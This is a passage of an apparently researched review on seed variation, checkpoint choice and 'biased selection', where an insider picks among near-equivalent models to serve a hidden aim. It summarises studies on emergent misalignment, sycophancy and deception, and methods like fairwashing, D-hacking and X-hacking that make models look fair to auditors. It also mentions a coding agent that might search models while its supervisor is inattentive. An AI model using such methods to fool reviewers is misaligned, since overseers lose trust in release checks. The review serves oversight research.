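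Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. They also point out that the low score may be an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter.

Changing the seed also altered how a model answered in ways the averages did not show. On logic questions with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown", changing the seed in one configuration cut the share of true statements that the model identified from 84.7% to 17.3%. Its results on the other two answers stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift from "true" to "unknown" rather than a loss of reasoning ability. A tendency to withhold judgement is closer to the traits an insider might care about than overall accuracy is. The language of the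 reasoning did not depend on the seed, and the typical chain of reasoning was entirely in Greek in all three runs.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ten versions of each Pythia model, covering five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss spiked during training. Individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between two versions of a model was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two versions can therefore get the same total score with noticeably different sets of right and wrong answers.

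Scores for gender bias varied widely across the Pythia seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to small or poorly designed tests rather than real differences between the models. An insider who tried to select a biased model by picking the highest score on such a test would mostly be selecting noise.

### Political preference and brand preference

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) directly estimates how much political preference varies between seeds. In one experiment, the researchers put three models through five post-training sequences, using data that favoured a political party to varying degrees, and repeated each sequence with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. If these figures are read as shares of answers, the range is 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points,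 and the 2 points assumed in the hypothetical release would be near the lower end. Choosing the most partisan of ten candidates would then gain about 2 to 12 points.

Preference tuning produced the least variation between seeds in all three models. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can add variation because the model generates some of its own training material at random. These figures are for a preference that the training data was designed to encourage, so a preference that nobody trained for could vary more or less.

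The trait in the hypothetical release is brand preference, which *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) traces through openly documented training pipelines. The paper cites earlier audits in which models favored well-known brands when two products had identical specifications, and in which rewording a request changed many of the recommendations. The first result suggests that many models share this preference, so an insider would have less variation to select from. The second makes the preference hard to measure, because the insider would need to test each candidate with many different wordings.

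### The same score with different errors

Two models can also get the same score on a test of misbehaviour and still misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) finetuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored the resulting 104 models on a widely used set of eight questions, which gives a single misalignment rate, and then measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

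Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical overall rates, the median pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models differed most. On this scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result. Measuring one model twice with different samples of questions produced a difference of only 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest differences were most often in deception. The overall rate still tracked the total amount of misbehaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was much less informative about the kind of misbehaviour.

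These differences did not arise by chance. The 104 models had different starting models or training data, and each was trained with only one seed. The result shows how much a single score can leave out, but not that candidates trained with the same recipe would differ as much.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of chance in medical imaging models. For each of 20 combinations of data set and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate model in their group of 50.

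Even so, the choice of model mattered for individual patients. The diagnosis depended on the seed in only 1.2% of cases for one combination used to classify blood cells, but in half of cases for one used on breast ultrasound. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that helps explain the difference. If two separately trained models have well-calibrated confidence, they disagree on roughly as many cases as each gets wrong. Better accuracy therefore limits disagreement about a diagnosis, but it does not limit disagreement in the same way on a question with no correct answer, such as which of two similar products to recommend.

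The groups of 50 also show that having the best validation score can be a weak reason for choosing a model, even when the score is reported truthfully. Developers use a validation set to choose between models and a separate test set to check the choice. In these experiments, a model's validation rank poorly predicted its test rank, so picking the validation leader was close to picking at random. The model on which Lockfisch and colleagues had tuned their training settings did not stand out from the other 49 either.

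An insider's private measurement can have the same problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines image classifiers whose resistance to small changes in the input can be proved mathematically. On a data set of handwritten digits, the seeds that looked most resistant on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On the Mars Frost data set, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

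### Checkpoints and stages of training

A developer with only one run can still choose among its checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps during their 40-step finetuning runs and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code with one seed and all of it with the other, but showed no significant misalignment. It was clearly misaligned by the end of both runs.

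Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. In five of them, an earlier checkpoint kept at least 90% of the coding skill without significant misalignment. Someone who judged these checkpoints by coding skill alone could consider several nearly equivalent, even though they differed in how misaligned they were. However, the training data was chosen to cause harm, so ordinary finetuning may not separate skill from behaviour as sharply.

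Sycophancy also changes during training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each stage in three open models. One of their tests, in which users state an opinion and ask the model to take a side, gave these results:

| Share of answers siding with the user (%) | Base model | After finetuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
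| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

In Olmo 3, sycophancy rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. Developers can choose when to end that stage, as the two releases of the larger 32B model showed. If sycophancy rises gradually during the stage, the choice of checkpoint also affects how often the model sides with its users. SmolLM3's sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed after finetuning. Yang and colleagues tested only the model at the end of each stage, so their results do not show how much neighbouring checkpoints differ.

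Which model shows more of a trait can also depend on the test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that every post-trained checkpoint abandons stated answers when a user objects, while base models rarely do. On a similar test by Yang and colleagues, base models abandoned a correct answer in 59–78% of cases, more often than the finetuned versions did. If careful researchers disagree about whether finetuning increases a trait, an insider could misjudge which of two similar candidates has more of it.

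### Evidence that the seed matters less

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) argue that random variation in finetuning has only a minor influence on cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They measured 32 biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, after finetuning each with three random seeds. On average, the bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did.

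They then finetuned each model on the data meant for the other. Versions of the same base model still resembled each other more than versions that shared finetuning data. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by finetuning data scored 0.028 on a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where higher is better. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned.

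The averages hide large differences in some individual biases, which Itzhak and colleagues report were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. When they averaged the three seeds and compared the result with the original developers' finetuned models, the correlations across biases were 0.49 and 0.59. That leaves roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, although differences in the finetuning method may account for part of it. An insider needs only one bias to vary, so a stable average over 32 biases provides limited reassurance.

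Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining is also compatible with the 278-model experiment, in which most of the variation came from the pretraining seed. They compared two base models with different designs and training data, and did not repeat pretraining with new seeds, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. One developer's candidates may all share the same training data but can differ in seed, so selecting among seeds will achieve little if the data determines a bias. An insider could exploit a bias that depends on the seed, but only at a developer that had pretrained the model more than once.

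In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for training runs that learned a narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Among pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, they recorded the largest gap in alignment. This gap shrank steadily as they added evaluation questions. The apparently better runs had mostly scored well by chance on a small test, and the search found no strong examples.

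This is the most direct evidence that the freedom to choose is limited, because the search looked for the combination that biased selection requires. However, it varied the schedule rather than the seed, and covered only one model and one training set. The training data pushed the model strongly towards misalignment, and lower loss generally went with worse behaviour. A trait that the data neither encourages nor discourages might vary more at the same loss.

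The result seems to conflict with that of Schreiber and Goldstein, who found checkpoints with similar skill but different alignment, possibly because the two groups defined equal performance differently. A skill score can level off while training loss continues to fall, so two checkpoints with the same score may be at different points in training. A tie on scores is the more relevant definition here because release decisions rely mainly on benchmark scores.

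Larger models may also vary less by chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. Late in training, these probabilities grew more alike in all but the smallest models, and they did so faster in larger ones. If the trend continues, different seeds of a commercial model would differ less than those of a six-layer transformer. But the convergence was stronger for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry content. Most company names are rare or carry content, so models with similar probabilities on average text may still differ on company names.

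### Which traits vary

The table sorts the traits by what happened when researchers retrained a model.

| Result | Trait | What changed between models | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Generalization after finetuning | Pretraining seed, 278 very small models | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| Varied | Fulfilling harmful requests | Finetuning seed, 1B model | 73% to 82% in the most extreme case |
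| Varied | Answering "true" rather than "unknown" | Finetuning seed | 84.7% to 17.3% of true statements identified |
| Varied | Party preference | Post-training seed, three models | Standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 |
| Probably varied | Emergent misalignment | Finetuning seed, 12 models | Significant with only one of two seeds in three models |
| Mostly stable | Average task accuracy | Pretraining seed, models up to 410M | Two outliers among 50 runs |
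| Mostly stable | Overall pattern of cognitive biases | Finetuning seed, 7B and 11B models | Slightly more variation than in knowledge scores |
| Stable | Language of reasoning | Finetuning seed | None in three runs |
| Stable | Alignment at a given training loss | Learning-rate schedule, 32B model | Gaps shrank with larger tests |

Most of the stable traits are either strongly determined by the training data or are averages over many separate behaviours. Single habits varied more, especially when they affected how a model answered questions it was uncertain about. But the sample is small, and several of the larger differences come from two or three runs or from the most extreme of many comparisons.

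None of these experiments measured the standard deviation between seeds for company recommendations or sycophancy, so the 2 points in the hypothetical release remain an assumption. None tested for rare hidden triggers either. The models compared across pretraining seeds had at most 410 million parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on different seeds in 2024 but did not make the checkpoints public. For finetuned candidates, a developer could measure the missing standard deviation without any new training by asking every version it already has the same thousand or so product questions.

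## Experiments in which someone selects for a hidden aim

In the seed experiments, the differences between models arose by chance, and nobody picked a model because of them. *Adversarial Multiplicity*, by Cassandra Chou, Benjamin Huynh, Allison Koenecke and Elizabeth Chin, simulates that kind of deliberate choice. Its hypothetical developer wants a particular answer, such as a refusal for one loan applicant, and tries different ordinary modelling choices until an accurate model gives it. The models are small programs that predict a yes or no from a table of facts about a person, not language models, but the search is biased selection as defined here.

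### An honest search and a motivated one

The experiment used four public data sets. HELOC covers about 10,000 applications for a home-equity credit line, and the task is to predict who will repay. COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants in a Florida county, and the task is to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The other two tasks are to predict which of 48,842 people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 (Adult) and which of 1,000 bank customers were good risks (German credit).

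Chou and colleagues first imitated an analyst with no stake in any individual case. For each of five model families, this analyst tries 30 random configurations of data cleaning, technical settings and starting seed. The analyst then adjusts each trained model's probabilities in four ways, which makes 600 candidates, and also tries every setting of a sixth family. The reference model is the one with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

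The motivated developer searches the same options much more thoroughly, trying 450 configurations for each of the five families and three seeds for each setting of the sixth. The developer also retrains each family's best honest model 20 times, changing only the seed, which brings the total to between 2,398 and 2,782 fits per data set. The developer keeps the models whose Brier score is within a set tolerance of the reference and picks whichever gives the wanted answer. At a tolerance of 1%, if the reference scores 0.200, any model scoring up to 0.202 qualifies.

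An ordinary data scientist could make any of these choices, and an auditor who reran the disclosed code would get the same model. Chou and colleagues contrast this with editing a model's weights directly. Editing can reverse almost any single decision, but the training code would expose it.

### How many decisions the search can reverse

The main result is reach, the share of people in the test data for whom at least one near-equivalent model reverses the reference model's decision. In the table, the number of near-equivalent models is in brackets.

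| Data set | Reach at 0.1% tolerance | Reach at 1% | Reach at 1%, several measures required | Reach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% (0) | 12.8% (56) | 9.3% | 61.9% (1,972) |
| COMPAS | 25.4% (30) | 38.4% (275) | 22.9% | 75.8% (1,405) |
| Adult | 1.7% (8) | 4.6% (90) | 3.4% | 18.3% (700) |
| German credit | 41.5% (12) | 48.5% (26) | 35.0% | 68.5% (294) |

(The 39 to 65 models mentioned earlier come from the same paper's separate experiment on editing weights.)

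The number of models matters less than how much they disagree. With 26 models on German credit, the developer could reverse nearly half of the decisions, but with 90 models on Adult, fewer than one in twenty. German credit is by far the smallest data set, and models trained on few examples can score alike while making different decisions about many individuals. Loosening the tolerance also had a large effect on HELOC, where the developer could reverse no decisions at 0.1% and most of them at 5%. Someone who can argue for a looser tolerance therefore gains more than someone who can only train extra models.

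Reach is easy to misread because it counts every decision that at least one model reverses, and that can be a different model for each person. Suppose each of the 26 German credit models reversed a random 2.5% of decisions, independently of the others. The share reversed by at least one model would be 1 − 0.975²⁶, or about 48%. Real reversals aren't independent, since they cluster on borderline cases, so a typical model in the experiment probably reversed more than 2.5% of decisions, though it still reversed far fewer than the reach suggests.

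Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which people released from Catalan prisons would return. For about 30% of the people in the test data, at least two models gave different predictions. But two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and the differences were mostly in borderline cases. The models also had to meet requirements that Chou and colleagues did not impose in their basic search, such as never lowering someone's risk score because of an unfavourable fact. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have limited the disagreement.

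Chou and colleagues tested a similar idea by requiring candidates to do well on more than the Brier score. A model also had to rank people correctly about as well as the best candidate, predict roughly the right overall rate, and avoid being much too confident or too cautious. Where the data recorded protected groups, the model's decisions could not differ significantly more between groups than the reference model's did. At 1% tolerance, these checks cut reach by 26% to 40%. The ranking check accounted for nearly all of the reduction on HELOC and Adult, while the confidence and overall-rate checks mattered most on German credit. A team adding tests to a release process may not know beforehand which one will constrain a motivated colleague.

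### An estimate about a climate nobody observed

A company sued over climate damage would have more use for a lower overall estimate than for one reversed decision. Chou and colleagues therefore repeated the search on 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of those days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained models on the days as they happened, then applied them to the same days with temperature and dryness adjusted to a pre-industrial climate. The result is the fraction of attributable risk,

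FAR = 1 − p₁/p₀,

where p₀ is the observed share of extreme days (380/17,910, or 2.1%) and p₁ is the average probability that the model predicts for the pre-industrial climate. The reference model gave 0.32, which attributes about a third of the risk to climate change.

Among 3,200 candidates, those within 1% of the reference model's Brier score gave values from −0.11 to 0.48. The lowest value means that climate change had made extreme fires slightly less likely, and the highest means that it accounted for nearly half of the risk. Their predictions of p₁ ranged from 1.1% to 2.4%, about a factor of two. When candidates had to pass several measures, the range of values narrowed to between 0.01 and 0.32. A defendant could still have reported almost no effect, but a plaintiff could not have exceeded the honest estimate. Even this stricter test involved a judgement call by Chou and colleagues,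 who loosened the original ranking rule because it excluded every model, including the reference.

The range is wide because the accuracy test covers only the observed climate. No one has outcomes from pre-industrial days, so models that match closely on the tested days can diverge on the pre-industrial ones. Estimates for single fires, the usual subject of a lawsuit, were even easier to manipulate. Some near-equivalent model reversed the sign of the estimate on 89% of the extreme days, and on 72% one did so even under several measures.

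### When someone brings a second model

A person harmed by a chosen model might respond by presenting another model that is just as accurate. An algorithm called Reconcile is meant to settle such disputes. It looks for a group of people for whom one model's predictions exceed the other's by at least 0.05, compares both models' predictions with what happened to those people, and corrects whichever model was further off. It repeats this until the two models differ by more than 0.05 on at most 2% of people, or until no correction helps.

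Chou and colleagues ran Reconcile on the reference model and a second, near-equivalent one. In one version, the second model was the one that most confidently reversed the decision about a given person. In the other, it was chosen arbitrarily. The table gives the share of people for whom both corrected models gave the reversed decision.

| Data set | Second model chosen to reverse the decision | Arbitrary second model | Ratio |
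|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.07% | 6.1 |
| COMPAS | 31.0% | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Adult | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.7 |
| German credit | 41.9% | 19.9% | 2.1 |

The chosen model also left the decision in dispute 2.0 to 4.4 times as often as an arbitrary one did.

These ratios do not show that Reconcile favours manipulators. An arbitrary model usually agrees with the reference about a given person, so there is usually no reversal for Reconcile to preserve. Much of the motivated developer's advantage comes from having found a model that disagrees. Chou and colleagues deliberately counted this advantage because finding such a model is part of the manipulation. When the two models did disagree, Reconcile typically resolved the disagreement. This is possible only because the data eventually record who repaid a loan or was rearrested. No comparable record exists for a question such as which of two similar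 products a chatbot should recommend.

### Choosing a fairer model on purpose

The freedom to choose among equally accurate models can also serve an openly declared aim, such as reducing discrimination. Under US law on lending, housing and employment, a company can be liable if its decisions harm a protected group more than others. It can defend the practice as a business necessity, for example by arguing that its model is the most accurate available. A plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists, because many models perform equally well on a given task. It concludes that companies in these fields should have a duty to look for one.

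The gain from a search depends on how the company carries it out. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) compared models drawn at random from the Rashomon set with the fairest model in it. They represent a model only by its yes-or-no decision about each person. They start from the most accurate possible model and ask which decisions to reverse. If a person has probability p of repaying, reversing the best guess adds |2p − 1| expected errors. With 1,000 applicants, a tolerance of half a percentage point of accuracy allows five more expected errors. That is enough to reverse 50 decisions about people with p = 0.55, at 0.1 errors each, but only five about people with p = 0.95. To close a gap in approval rates, the algorithm reverses decisions that narrow it, beginning with those that add the fewest expected errors, until the gap closes or the tolerance is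 used up.

On German credit and on a set of health records, this removed the whole gap between the groups and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Doing so on Adult lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Here too, building a model for a purpose achieved much more than picking one from a finished pool. On German credit, picking the fairest of about 40 random models would have reduced the gap by 46%, even with a tolerance of two points. On the health records, random draws from the full set helped little.

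Dai and colleagues' set includes every possible list of decisions, many of which ordinary training could never produce. Their results for the fairest model are therefore a limit that a company or an insider choosing among trained models would usually not reach.

A deliberate search also changed whose decisions were reversed. At the tolerance where the gap on German credit disappeared, random models reversed the decisions of 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the fairest model reversed those of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Someone comparing the fairest model with many near-equivalent ones could have seen that it was unusual, but not why anyone had chosen it.

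Gains measured during development may also matter less once people use the model. In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo looked for fairer models within 1% of the best one. In the training data, the rate at which the ordinary models wrongly predicted reoffending differed by an average of 30 points between the most and least affected groups. Among people released in the test year, the difference was only 2.5 points, so a fairness search had little to improve. An insider who measures a trait on unrepresentative questions could likewise select for a difference that users never encounter.

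### Fairwashing, D-hacking and X-hacking

One concealed version of this search is called fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that must explain its decisions to people who are suing it. The company keeps its unfair model and generates hundreds of simple rule lists that imitate it. It discards those that are more than half as unfair as the model and presents the closest imitation among the rest as its explanation. On the Adult dataset, the chosen rules matched 90.8% of the model's decisions. The gap between men and women was 0.058 under the rules and 0.13 under the model.

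A later study by some of the same researchers, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations worked about as well for people they had not been built for, and even for other models. This made detection look harder, because an auditor could not expose the explanations merely by checking whether they stopped matching the decisions. In fairwashing, however, the company selects the explanation and leaves the model that makes the decisions unchanged.

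In D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, a developer searches for a model that looks fair on a particular sample. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, each on ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression was the least fair type, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points between men and women, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. Yet on one of the ten splits its gap was 6.74 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who preferred logistic regression for other reasons could have reported only that split. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that different ways of evaluating one model can produce very different fairness scores, so a developer can make a model look fairer without changing it.

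Unlike a private trait measurement, D-hacking gives an insider a respectable reason to show colleagues. The reason is weak because the result behind it probably wouldn't hold up on new data, but colleagues who trust that result may never ask for a repeat.

X-hacking comes closest to biased selection because the developer changes the model itself and can defend every step. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) looked for models that appeared not to rely on a certain input. For example, a credit model might appear to give little weight to a sensitive fact about applicants. They measured reliance with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs to show how much each contributed. For each of 23 data sets, they ran an automated search for a model that was at least as accurate as a standard one but whose three most important inputs, according to SHAP, did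 not include the standard model's top input. The search succeeded on 15 data sets within an hour, and on 14 of those in less than six minutes.

The bar was lower than it would be for an insider at an AI developer. A model only had to match a standard method with default settings, whereas a release candidate competes with the best models colleagues have produced. Even so, in a longer test of 92 inputs, the search still failed for 20 after 12 hours. Simulations suggested that it failed because a model can shift its apparent reliance from one input to another only if both carry much the same information. When an input provides information that no other does, ignoring it makes the model less accurate.

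Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice. They note that one co-author of a study could use it without the others knowing, and an insider on a release team is in the same position. The search does not require a dishonest person. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told to optimize some objective might search through models this way while its supervisor was inattentive.

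### How much of this applies to language models

A search found no similar experiments on language models, though a more thorough search might find some. None of the work described so far gave someone a hidden aim and a set of near-equivalent checkpoints to choose from, then measured what that person could achieve.

The available evidence covers parts of the problem. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that nearly all models of one kind exceeded 99% on the development set for a language task but scored from 10% to 70% on a harder test. Ten seeds of a single model ranged from 54% to 73%. A researcher could have published the best seed and called the method superior, so the paper advises against tuning the seed. *Agaram 2.5B*, the small Tamil model, shows how much discretion can remain even under a rule fixed in advance. Its developers waived one failed item, a question in which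 the user falsely claims that the model had earlier identified itself as Gemma, a Google model. They also disclosed four other departures from their written plans. Nothing suggests a hidden aim, but a less candid team could have made similar exceptions for an undisclosed reason.

The numbers from Chou and colleagues do not carry over directly to language-model releases. Their developer combined six model families with different ways of preparing the data, and fit more than 2,000 models. A language-model release usually has far fewer candidates, and they are more closely related. The closest comparison would be the 20 retrainings per family that differed only in random seed, but Chou and colleagues do not report separately how far choosing among those could advance a hidden aim. They also warn that language models may behave differently from the models they tested.

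A second difference is that the developer needs to reverse only one decision, while an insider who wants a chatbot to recommend one company more often needs to change a general habit. An applicant's refusal is reversed if one borderline prediction crosses a threshold, regardless of how the model treats everyone else, but the insider needs many answers to shift in the same direction. Unrelated changes mostly cancel out in the average, so a reach of 48.5% is little guide to how far that average could move.

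Some insiders, though, might care only about how the model answers a single question, such as whether a certain executive was to blame for an accident. If the candidates are evenly balanced on that question, even a small pool could contain a model that usually gives the preferred answer. The disagreements between Pythia seeds on individual questions suggest that such narrow aims are easier to achieve by selection than broad ones.

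For a broad aim, the wildfire experiment is a better guide than reach. The developer in that experiment was able to shift an average over thousands of predictions because the accuracy test did not cover the conditions that mattered. Similarly, release tests do not usually measure brand preference. But any colleague with access to the candidates can test their brand preference, whereas no one can observe fires in a pre-industrial climate. An insider would therefore have an advantage only until someone else ran that test.

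The experiments also leave deniability largely untested. Chou and colleagues worked out what an auditor could detect from the kinds of information it receives, but they did not ask real auditors to tell honest choices from motivated ones in a mixed set. A language-model developer could run that test with checkpoints it already has. It could give some staff a secret preference to follow when choosing a checkpoint and give others none, then have reviewers read both groups' explanations for their choices.

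## What published records show about how released models were chosen

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) call picking from several final candidates "a very common scenario" in language model development. They describe the choice as a compromise across many tests, in which a clear lead on one prominent leaderboard can decide it. Several of them work at Cohere, which builds language models, so they are probably describing what they have seen.

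The cases below come from developers' own documents. They show what kinds of reasons a team accepts for preferring one version of a model, and how much of the decision an outsider can check. None of the cases is known to involve an insider with a secret aim.

### Three candidates and three reasonable rules

The team behind Soofi S, a German–English model, tried a range of weight averages and then kept a single checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* gives the scores behind that decision. The team built 22 merged models, varying the stretch of training they covered and how heavily later checkpoints counted. It compared these with the checkpoint it had already selected, but left one merge out of the ranking because its results were incomplete.

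The team compared the candidates on two measures in each language, accuracy at picking the right answer from a list and bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a reference text, and lower is better. The team ranked the candidates on each of the four measures and averaged the ranks. The table shows the selected checkpoint and two of the merges.

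| Candidate | English bits per byte | German bits per byte | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected checkpoint | 0.4390 | 0.3656 | 77.39 | 80.10 | 9.25 |
| Equal average of the selected checkpoint and 12 later ones | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.28 | 80.34 | 3.00 |
| Weighted average of the selected checkpoint and 15 earlier ones | 0.4397 | 0.3641 | 77.37 | 80.27 | 6.75 |

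Seven merges had a better average rank than the selected checkpoint. The team kept the checkpoint because it was better in English and no merge was better at everything. The team had also already used it for the main evaluation and as the starting point for training on long documents, so switching would presumably have meant repeating both.

Each of the three candidates in the table could be chosen under some reasonable rule. A team that prioritised English would keep the selected checkpoint. A team that used average rank would choose the merge with later checkpoints, and one that used the mean of the two accuracy scores would choose the merge with earlier checkpoints, which leads by a hundredth of a point. A team could also have favoured either merge for its German, since one of the project's stated aims was to improve the weak coverage of German in open models. The comparison has no error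 bars, and differences this small may be noise.

Average rank also makes small differences look large. When 22 candidates lie within a fraction of a point of each other, a model can fall many places by losing a tenth of a point, which is a good reason not to follow the ranking blindly.

However, the team had relied on the same measure, average rank, for an earlier decision. To choose the German part of the training data, it trained a small model on each of 12 data mixes. One mix had an average rank of 1.75 and the runner-up 3.25, which the team considered a clear win. Their raw scores were almost equal, differing by 0.003 bits per byte in each language and 0.1 points in German accuracy, and the runner-up was slightly ahead in English accuracy. The team therefore chose a data mix based on a lead of 1.5 ranks, but kept its selected checkpoint even though another led it by more than six.

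The two situations differed in that no mix was already in use, and the winning mix had also ranked best on average over all of its training. Both decisions are easy to defend. But if someone on the team had argued for a merge because of its rank, colleagues who had just chosen the data by rank would have had little reason to be suspicious.

The choice of data mix may also have affected untested traits more than the choice of checkpoint did. The winning mix was one of three that included articles from an archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals. There is no sign that those articles gave the model a slant on any public question, but none of the four measures would have detected one.

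The Soofi team also disclosed a training stage that it abandoned. It continued training past the selected checkpoint for about 300 billion more tokens, then set the results aside because they showed no clear improvement. The best-ranked merges came from this stage. Without it, the report would still have looked complete, and readers would not have known that those candidates existed.

Outsiders can check more about this model than they usually can about a commercial one. The team published training logs and results for each task, and promised to release the weights, the evaluation code and selected intermediate checkpoints. Anyone with several checkpoints could measure a trait that the developers did not, such as brand preference, and see whether the selected one differs noticeably from the others.

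### A narrow average and an adjustable blend

SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, had less freedom to choose among checkpoints when it built A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion parameters. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team averaged the last six pretraining checkpoints, giving more weight to the recent ones. The checkpoints were spaced 1.6 billion tokens apart, so all six fall within about 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or 0.1%.

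The six checkpoints are so closely related that an insider who argued for averaging only five, or for weighting them equally, would probably gain almost nothing. The team reports that the average was consistently better than any single checkpoint, but an outsider would need the separate checkpoints to confirm this.

Post-training left far more to people's judgement. During reinforcement learning, the A.X K2 team repeatedly examined intermediate checkpoints to find the model's weakest behaviours, generated data to correct them, and changed the mix before the next stage. Someone had to decide which behaviours counted as weak and which to correct first. A colleague with a hidden preference could have influenced those decisions, but that would go beyond choosing among checkpoints and leave evidence in the training set.

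*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a final choice about how much weight to give each of two versions of a model. The model generates video of what would happen if someone took a given action in a given scene. The team trained its video component in four stages. In Stage IV, another model scored the generated videos on qualities such as realistic movement, and the team trained PAN 2 to raise those scores. Because the scoring covered only part of what the team wanted, further training could have improved the scored qualities at the expense of others. The team therefore released a weighted average of the Stage III model (70%) and the Stage IV model (30%).

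This had a visible cost. On the team's test of whether actions take effect in the right order, the Stage III model scored 78.8%, the Stage IV model 87.3% and the released blend 81.6%. The blend was close to what a straight line between the two models would predict:

0.7 × 78.8 + 0.3 × 87.3 ≈ 81.4.

On this test, shifting ten percentage points of weight to Stage IV would have raised the score by about 0.85 points. If an untested trait behaves the same way, whoever sets the percentages can place it anywhere between its values in the two models, which is finer control than picking a checkpoint gives.

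The straight line does not fit every result. Scores for remembering objects that are out of sight rose to 91.1% after Stage II and 93.1% after Stage IV, but the released blend scored 90.4%. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement over the stages as steady. If so, the blend scored slightly below both of the models it came from, though the small difference may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues explain why they blended the two models, cite earlier work that used the same remedy, and report scores for all four stages, so readers can see any performance lost by blending. They also published the final model's weights and the training code. Someone who privately preferred an untested behaviour of the Stage III model could have given the same explanation. An outsider would need to test the two original models as well as the released one to find out whether the blend favoured such a behaviour.

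### Choosing what the tests contain

Teams also decide how to run a test and which questions to count. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the team describes filtering LongBench v2, a test of 503 questions about long documents. The test's makers describe it as entirely in English, but the team found Chinese characters in 87 questions and removed those questions for every model. A.X K2's score rose from 62.2 to 63.9, the other three models' scores fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and A.X K2 moved from third place to second. The team reports both sets of results and says that the filter changed the ranking.

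The settings matter even more for PAN 2. Physics-IQ Verified compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. PAN 2 scored 37.5 on it with its normal settings, and 49.4 when the team had a separate language model rewrite the scene descriptions and added lists of errors to avoid. The team used the second set-up because a competitor had done something similar for its own leaderboard entry. Chen and colleagues report both scores.

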